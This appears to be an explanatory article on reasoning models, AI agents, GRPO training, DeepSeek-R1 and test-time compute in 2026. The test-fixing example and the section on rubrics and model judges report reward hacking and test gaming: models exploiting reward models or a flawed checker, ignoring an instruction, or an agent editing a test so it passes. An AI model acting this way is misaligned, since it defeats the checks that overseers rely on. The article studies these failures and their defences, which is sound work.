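# Reasoning models and AI agents as the main source of recent AI progress

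## What are reasoning models and AI agents, and what is claimed about them?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can take an action (open a file, run a program, search the web), see the result and choose the next action. Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 combine the two, with a reasoning model choosing the actions in the loop. Many people who follow the field attribute the largest gains in AI since late 2024 to these two developments. A common view is that these gains came from many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

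### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of one, and for any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability goes to "Paris". To produce writing, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for each new token. Developers charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model of the American company Anthropic, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade blog's roundup of prices and dates.

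The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called the model's parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and after every batch adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. No human has to label the answers, because the text supplies them. Predicting so much text well requires grammar, facts, several programming languages and some understanding of how arguments work, and the model learns a fair amount of each. The result is a base model. Its knowledge ends where its training text ends, which is June 2026 for Fable 5.2.

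A base model continues text, which does not always produce a helpful answer. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. Part of it is imitation, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Another part, reinforcement learning, matters most for reasoning models.

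In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. A language model acts by writing an answer. Suppose a model attempts the same programming problem ten times and two attempts work. The training program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other eight a reward of 0, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the working attempts somewhat more likely and the failures somewhat less likely. On the next round, perhaps three in ten succeed. The program repeats this process over a great many problems.

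The reward can come from people. Developers made the earlier chatbots usable by having raters compare answers and training the model towards those the raters preferred. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes a test. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Reasoning models learn mainly from verifiable rewards, which are inexpensive and leave little room for dispute.

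### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, consists of real programming jobs, and the grade depends on whether the person who maintains the software would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 research tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.

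Developers publish dozens of such scores with every release, so several organisations combine them into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from all the main developers, builds its Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In the October 2026 version, 60% of the index is based on private questions or held-out answers. These are withheld because a public question may appear in a model's training text, which would make a right answer little evidence of ability.

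Benchmarks also become less useful once they are "saturated", meaning that the best models solve nearly every question and can no longer be told apart by their scores. In October, Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks from its index and removed saturated questions from another. These changes keep the index useful for ranking current models but make it unsuitable for comparisons with last year, so the firm launched a separate index meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

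### One failing test, three systems

Programmers write small automatic tests that check whether their code still does what it should. For example, an online shop might list a customer's orders ten to a page. One function calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of orders by ten, dropping the remainder and adding one. This correctly gives three pages for 25 orders, but it also gives three for 20 orders, which need only two, so a test fails. The programmer asks an AI system for help.

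Given the function and the error message, a chatbot (here, a model that answers straight away) replies with the first plausible fix, which might well be "remove the added one". The failing test would then pass. But 25 orders would now get two pages, so the last five would be missing from the site, and the programmer or a customer would only discover this later.

A reasoning model receives the same function and the same message, but writes a chain of thought before it replies. It tries 20 orders without the added one and gets two. It then tries 25, gets two again, and finds that five orders are missing. It concludes that the division has to round up, and checks a rounding formula against both numbers before offering it. The answer is better because the model caught a mistake before replying. The programmer still has to paste in the formula and run the tests.

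An agent gets the instruction "make the failing test pass", along with access to the project's files and a terminal. It runs the tests, reads the error, opens the right file and makes the same rounding change. When it runs all the tests again, a different test elsewhere in the project fails. That test requires that a customer with no orders still see one empty page, but rounding up zero gives zero pages. The agent adds a minimum of one page, reruns the tests and, once they all pass, reports what it changed.

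The reasoning model could not have identified the empty page with certainty, however long it reasoned, because the programmer had not pasted in that file. The agent found it by running the code. But the ability to act also creates new ways to fail. An agent with write access could edit the test so that it passes, which would satisfy the literal instruction but leave the shop broken.

In current products, the chat model, the reasoning model and the agent are often one model in different settings. TecAdmin notes that Fable 5.2 always reasons and that developers can only choose how much effort it spends. Whether such a model works as a chat partner or as an agent depends on the harness, the software around it that supplies tools and runs the loop.

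### From a prompting trick to agents that run for hours

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large language model solves more arithmetic word problems if the prompt contains a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, changes the prompt but not the model's parameters.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used reinforcement learning to train a model called o1 to produce long chains of thought without being told to in the prompt. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 that December. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, OpenAI reported 83% for o1 against 13% for GPT-4o, its general model of the time. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, described spending more computation on the answer as a second way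 to improve AI, alongside the older way of building a bigger model with more data. OpenAI kept the chain of thought itself hidden from users.

That secrecy delayed competitors by about four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 at lower cost, and published both the model and an account of how it was trained.

Coding agents came into general use during 2025, with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) dates the start of the agent era, "for many developers", to Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, the last of which appeared in February 2025. Anthropic has an interest in crediting its own products, though the timing fits.

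By 2026 users were leaving agents to work for hours, and sometimes days. Some systems began to split a job among many copies of a model. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, could divide a task among 100 sub-agents, and K2.6 raised that to 300 in April.

Long agent runs sometimes end badly. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) relays a complaint from the reviewer Theo Browne, who had asked a new OpenAI model to build a level for the video game Outer Wilds. Two hours in, the agent stopped to ask him which of two video file names one of its own internal components used, although he had no way of knowing.

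### The leading models at the end of November 2026

Three American companies released new top models within ten days of each other in November. Anthropic's *Announcements* list Claude Fable 5.2 under 9 November, together with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, reserved for organisations Anthropic has vetted. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model a day later. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest work and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. Google released another model on 18 November, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as capable of frontier-level work at a lower cost.

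Which of them leads depends on the ranking used. The table shows scores on the Artificial Analysis index, reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), alongside scores from Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Arena scores are for building web pages and come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese outlet IT之家.

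| Model | Developer | Released | Artificial Analysis index, highest setting | Arena, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 65 | 1822 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 | 1761 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 60 | 1769 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | 57 | 1755 |

Arena's scores have a margin of about 15 points either way, so the lower three are effectively tied there. Arena's overall ranking for the last full week of November has a different order, with Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth. The blogger thezvi adds that Fable loses its lead on the Artificial Analysis index one effort setting down, where it ties with Astra at 62. The two also tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Thezvi also reports that most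 of the user feedback he collected on Astra was negative, which no one would expect from these scores.

### The claim in three parts

The claim that reasoning models and agents are driving steady, incremental progress packs several statements into one sentence, and they need different evidence.

1. Recent progress in AI is incremental.
2. Its main sources are step-by-step reasoning and agents.
3. The trend will continue.

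Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they might think o1 was a true breakthrough, and so reject the word "incremental", but agree that reasoning and agents account for most of the progress since. Progress might also stall next year, but that would not make either claim about the past less true.

An incremental gain builds on existing methods and is small compared with the total progress over the period. A breakthrough is a single identifiable change that moves capability clearly above its earlier trend. What a company says at launch is no guide to which of these a new model represents. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial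 general intelligence.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came eleven weeks later and raised the score on the Artificial Analysis index from 57 to 62. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Gains of about five points look small, unlike the cut in cost. But several such gains in a row add up quickly, which is why the definition compares each gain with the total for the period.

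Developers change many things at once, so the sources of progress are harder to identify than its size is to measure. A new model may have a better base model, more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and a better harness, which is the software around the model. Isolating the effect of one change requires holding the rest fixed. One such comparison tested GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. thezvi reproduces results from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, in which the model scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's own tools. The model was the same both times, so the gain of nearly 30 points came from the harness. Anyone who credits a gain to "reasoning" has to rule out changes like this, as well as growth in pretraining.

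In forecasts, "the trend" could mean benchmark scores, the length of the tasks that agents finish or the cost of each task, and these don't necessarily move together. Forecasts also have to account for companies' decisions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models to alignment projects.

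## How is a language model trained to reason step by step?

After pretraining, a model can write plausible step-by-step reasoning, but much of it is wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that ends in a correct answer. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, so the usual reference is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's account of how it trained R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues published the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025.

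### One round of training

1. The training program draws a batch of questions. DeepSeek used 32 at a time.
2. The model writes several full attempts at each question (16 in DeepSeek's case), each with its own chain of thought and final answer.
3. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the chain of thought.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the same question. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in the other attempts less likely.
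5. The program draws new questions and repeats.

The training questions must have answers that can be checked automatically. DeepSeek's set contained 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 real bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically. People supplied the questions and answers but did not have to write out the reasoning in between.

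### The GRPO objective

Step 4 needs a rule for how hard to push each attempt. DeepSeek's rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts from the advantage, which measures how an attempt did against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean R) / std R

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, mean R is the group's average reward, and std R is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average.

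Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a question and gets 2 right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A rare success is therefore weighted three times as heavily as a common failure. If 6 of the 8 had been right, each success would have an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

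The training program then changes the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over all the questions in the batch:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min[ ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

- G is the number of attempts in the group, and Σᵢ adds up over them.
- π is the model in training, and π_old is the slightly older copy that wrote the attempts.
- ρᵢ is the probability ratio, π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q). It shows how much more likely attempt oᵢ at question q has become since the older copy wrote it. A ratio of 1 means no change.
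- The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses.
- D(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, π_ref, and β sets the price of drifting.

Clipping is used because a handful of attempts is a noisy sample, and the program makes several updates from it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so by the last batch the model already differed from the copy that had generated them. For one of the correct attempts above, with ε at 0.2, the term in the sum is 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.90 once the attempt's probability has risen by 10%. At 20% the term reaches 2.08 and stops growing, so it no longer pushes the probability up until the program generates new attempts. The term for a wrong attempt likewise stops changing once that attempt's probability has fallen by 20%.

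Developers disagree widely about how tightly to limit the ratio. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which barely restricts it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low limit prevents the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

The drift penalty equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the attempt divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the current model gives the attempt half the reference's probability, x is 2 and the penalty is 0.31. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from its starting point over a long run.

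GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory and computation than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. This is hard when the chain of thought is long, because the model may later revise what it wrote earlier. GRPO omits this network and uses the group's average reward as its baseline. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

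### Questions that are too easy or too hard

If all 8 attempts are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The numerator of each advantage and the standard deviation are then both zero, and in practice the software sets the advantages to zero. The model learns nothing from the question, although the developer has paid for 8 long answers.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a group of attempts gives no signal because all of them are right or all are wrong. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of this for a group of G attempts is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. When the model gets a question right one time in ten, 43% of groups of 8 give no signal. The share is 92% when it is right one time in a hundred, and below 1% when it is right half the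 time. Doubling the group to 16 attempts lowers the 43% to 19% but takes twice the compute.

Developers therefore need questions that the model sometimes gets right, and they need harder ones as it improves. If the model almost never succeeds, they can help it at first. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to program in Q, a terse language used in finance and rare on the web. After training with plain GRPO, the model wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. The researchers then put two solved examples in front of half the training questions and phased them out by the end of the run. The resulting model solved 26.3% of the problems, with no examples in the test prompts. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, however, the method lowered the score on two of five puzzle tasks.

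The size of the base model also matters. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, the American school mathematics contest OpenAI had used to test o1. These small models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve.

### Repairs to GRPO

Two revisions from 2025, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, keep the basic method but fix particular faults. According to Bansal and colleagues, DAPO resamples the groups whose rewards are all equal, so that they no longer waste space in the batch.

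DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can only rise to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. An unusual but useful step therefore becomes more common only slowly. Bansal and colleagues train with similar limits, 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases.

Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight, for no good reason, to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With 4 correct attempts out of 8, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every push. With 1 correct out of 8, it is 0.33, so dividing by it triples every push.

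Many versions of GRPO also distort training by averaging each attempt's contribution over its own tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Dr. GRPO drops this averaging as well.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested the method in its simplest form with R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers because it thought human solutions would limit what the model tried. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the tags.

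Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the easier problems soon levelled off above 90%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may explain some of the late rethinking.

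R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning from its pretraining text, which included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on the 2025 contest, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary chat version. So the method works without leaked examples of o1-style reasoning, but this doesn't settle the dispute over whether it creates new abilities or draws out existing ones.

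R1-Zero was not a usable product. Its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining text. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags, so training did not correct these problems. The model was also poor at writing and general conversation.

### From R1-Zero to R1

To make R1, DeepSeek alternated imitation with reinforcement learning:

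1. It collected thousands of readable chains of thought. R1-Zero wrote most of the raw material, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it, and people checked the result. The base model trained on these examples.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers and kept the correct, readable ones. These made about 600,000 examples, to which it added 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks, and it trained on all 800,000.
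4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with automatic checks for reasoning questions and learned scores for helpfulness and safety on the rest.

The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* show what each training stage contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and in AlpacaEval 2.0, another model compares answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
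|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Most of this work went into making the model pleasant to use. R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on AIME and did worse on some hard tests, including a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero). In a separate trial on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores.

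The whole process, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000. That figure excludes the much larger cost of pretraining the base model.

### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families by imitation alone. Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. The smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

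DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and scored 47.0% on AIME. Another copy, trained only on R1's examples, scored 72.6%. For a small model, learning from a stronger model's reasoning took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning. Someone still has to train the stronger model first, which is why *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that further advances will need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

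### What changed by 2026

R1 is now nearly two years old, and its scores are useful only as a record of what its training method achieved. The technical reports that open laboratories published in 2026 describe methods with the same core. The biggest changes are in how these methods combine skills and handle long tasks.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, instead of putting one model through every stage. Each expert is trained first by imitation and then with GRPO. DeepSeek then merges the experts into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the experts act as teachers and the merged model is the student. The student writes its own answers, rather than copying the teacher's text as in ordinary distillation. The training program compares the student's probability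 for each token with the teacher's, and makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. The student is therefore corrected on its own mistakes at every token, whereas GRPO gives a single score for the whole answer.

Other developers use the technique too. Nvidia's 2026 report on Nemotron-Cascade 2 has "multi-domain on-policy distillation" in its title. *Open-MOPD* (2026), which cites that report, deals with the uneven abilities a merged model can have as a result of learning from several teachers.

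R1 was weak on long tasks. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long and held up training. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a way to avoid this delay. One set of machines keeps generating attempts while another updates the model, so the slowest attempt doesn't hold up the rest. Some attempts therefore come from an outdated copy of the model, and Z.ai clips the probability ratio for each token to limit the harm to training. The company trained GLM-5 on more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks, where a single attempt can involve many tool calls.

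### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

An outcome reward is crude because it doesn't distinguish between the steps of a solution. If a solution has nine correct steps and an error in the tenth, GRPO makes all ten less likely. If two errors happen to cancel out, it makes both errors more likely. These effects partly average out over thousands of questions, but the model needs many attempts to learn which steps mattered.

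A process reward model is meant to fix this by scoring each step. It is a second model, which learns from examples of good and bad steps. Bansal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which step-level rewards beat outcome rewards on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek nevertheless tried the approach and dropped it, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
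- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and human labelling is too slow to scale.
- The model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the scorer.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, but concluded that their benefit in training did not justify the extra computation.

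*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning, without using step labels. A program groups similar steps into kinds, which might correspond to planning, calculating or checking, and links two kinds whenever one directly follows the other. The reward is higher when this network has tight clusters and short paths. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with GRPO averaged 72.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.7% when trained with rewards for correct answers and 64.5% before training.

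A half-point difference is too small to show that rewarding good structure works better than rewarding correct answers. A third version, which rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts, scored 71.1%. Since such different rewards produced similar scores, this model, which could already reason well, may have needed only a little more training with almost any sensible reward.

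### Rubrics and model judges

Most useful work, such as summarizing a legal document or writing a story, has no known answer that a program can check against, so developers need a reward that involves judgment. The easiest case is a question with a short, known answer that can be worded in many ways. A language model can compare the response with the known answer, and DeepSeek found such comparisons hard for the model in training to exploit.

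For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with a preference, to predict which answer people would find more helpful. The model in training soon exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so its helpfulness reward kept rising while its performance on programming-contest problems fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning a high score without the quality the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the late timing to the need to establish solid reasoning first.

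A rubric makes the judgment more explicit by listing criteria, and a judge model scores the answer on each one. Bansal and colleagues used a rubric to train a small model that rewrites users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, keeps the names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each. If the criteria had equal weight, scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1 would come to 6 points out of 8, a reward of 0.75.

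Graded scores also reduce the number of wasted groups. If all 8 rewrites fail, some still fail by less than others, and GRPO can learn from the difference. The rubric, combined with a graded measure of the search results, produced unequal rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for pass-or-fail scoring. The final gain was modest, at most 6.7% on the researchers' measures of search quality, and they tested the method on general-knowledge questions rather than the financial documents it was meant for.

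A judge model makes errors, and training will reward outputs that exploit them. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, rewarding it based on a judge's preference between each story and a human-written one. The model's stories won more often but became less varied and less like human writing. The researchers measured the results with a different, stronger judge so that the training judge's errors wouldn't mislead them.

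Automatic checks have the same weakness when they cover only part of what people want. When Damani and colleagues rewarded bug fixes for passing tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to. It also learned to exploit a deliberately flawed checker for a number puzzle instead of solving the puzzle.

Developers have several partial defences. Bansal and colleagues compared their judge's scores with experts' grades before training on them, and used a drift penalty a hundred times as large as DeepSeek's to keep the model from producing odd text that scored well. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to tell human work from machine work, and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by that model's estimate of the probability that a human had written it. To earn a high reward, a bug fix then had to pass the tests and resemble a programmer's patch.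 Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small.

On the flawed puzzle, the share of real solutions rose from 20% to 60%. In story writing, the hardest of the three to check, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean parity.

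## Why does more thinking give better answers, and what does it cost?

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, whether it is asked for a difficult proof or the capital of France. Writing a chain of thought lets it do more computation before it answers, because each extra token adds another round. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute. More of it improves the answers to many kinds of questions, but it adds to the cost of each use.

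### What the written steps do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, has 61 layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the model can do at most 61 stages of calculation in sequence before it produces a token. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can do about 61,000 stages before it answers, because each new token goes through the whole stack again and the model can use all the earlier tokens as input.

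The text also serves as working memory. To multiply 37 by 48, a model can write 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, then read both numbers back and add them to get 1,776. A model that answers at once has to work out both products inside the network before it writes the first digit.

Some problems require working through steps in order. For example, a model might be given a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups and asked where a ball under one of them ends up. It can track the ball by writing down its position after each instruction. Without those notes, it has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, and it will fail if the list is long enough.

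Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They asked what a transformer can compute if the number of steps it may write grows with the input length, n.

| Steps before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A small class of problems that excludes following the cups |
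| Logarithmic | 10 | Slightly more at best, but still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Linear | 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 (n²) | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the class known as P |

A model therefore gains a clear new ability from a chain of thought that is as long as its input, but little from a short one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a related result by Li and colleagues, in which a chain of thought lets a model with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many more.

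The "cannot" results in these proofs rest on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The "can" results use a simplified transformer and show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In practice, longer reasoning alone did little for older models. According to Epoch AI, asking the original GPT-4 to think for longer brought sharply diminishing returns. Long chains of thought became useful once reinforcement learning had trained models to use them.

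### One long chain or many attempts

Developers can use test-time compute in two ways. They can let the model write one longer chain of reasoning, in which it can check its work, find a mistake and go back. Or they can run the model many times on the same question and choose among the answers. These attempts run at the same time, so they finish sooner than one long chain, but none can build on what another has found.

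The simplest way to choose is a vote. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and the software takes the majority answer from five independent attempts. The majority is right when three, four or five attempts are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting over five attempts raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, and 25 attempts would raise it to 85%. But voting amplifies the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and 25 attempts lower that to 15%.

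Real questions differ from this example in two ways. First, when a question has many possible answers, wrong attempts tend to be spread across several of them, so a correct answer that turns up in only 40% of attempts can still be the most common. Second, a model may be more accurate on some questions than on others, which its average accuracy doesn't show. If it always solves six questions out of ten and never solves the other four, its average is 60% and voting doesn't change it.

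Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced this kind of voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Voting among 40 attempts per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school arithmetic problems from 57% to 74%. The 83% that OpenAI reported for o1 on the AIME mathematics contest also came from a vote, among 64 attempts, compared with an average of 74% for a single attempt.

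The other way to choose is best-of-n, in which a verifier scores the n answers and the software keeps the best one. A verifier can be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. With a perfect verifier, one correct attempt is enough. The model that is right 60% of the time has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of producing at least one correct answer in five. For the model that is right 40% of the time, the chance is 92%, compared with 32% for the vote. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts pass@k.

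Much of this benefit disappears when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and its verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being right. Running 1,000 attempts produces more accepted answers, but each still has about a 9% chance of being right. Best-of-n is therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, where checking is reliable. OpenAI's o1 scored 93% on AIME when a learned scorer chose from 1,000 attempts.

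### How much accuracy extra compute buys

With o1 in September 2024, OpenAI published two charts that plot accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and the other for test-time compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* credits them with introducing many people to this kind of graph. Each equal step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the compute by the same factor, so a straight line means that equal gains in accuracy need ever larger increases in compute.

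OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but relative increases in compute can still be estimated from distances along them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 9 percentage points per doubling. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 5 points per doubling.

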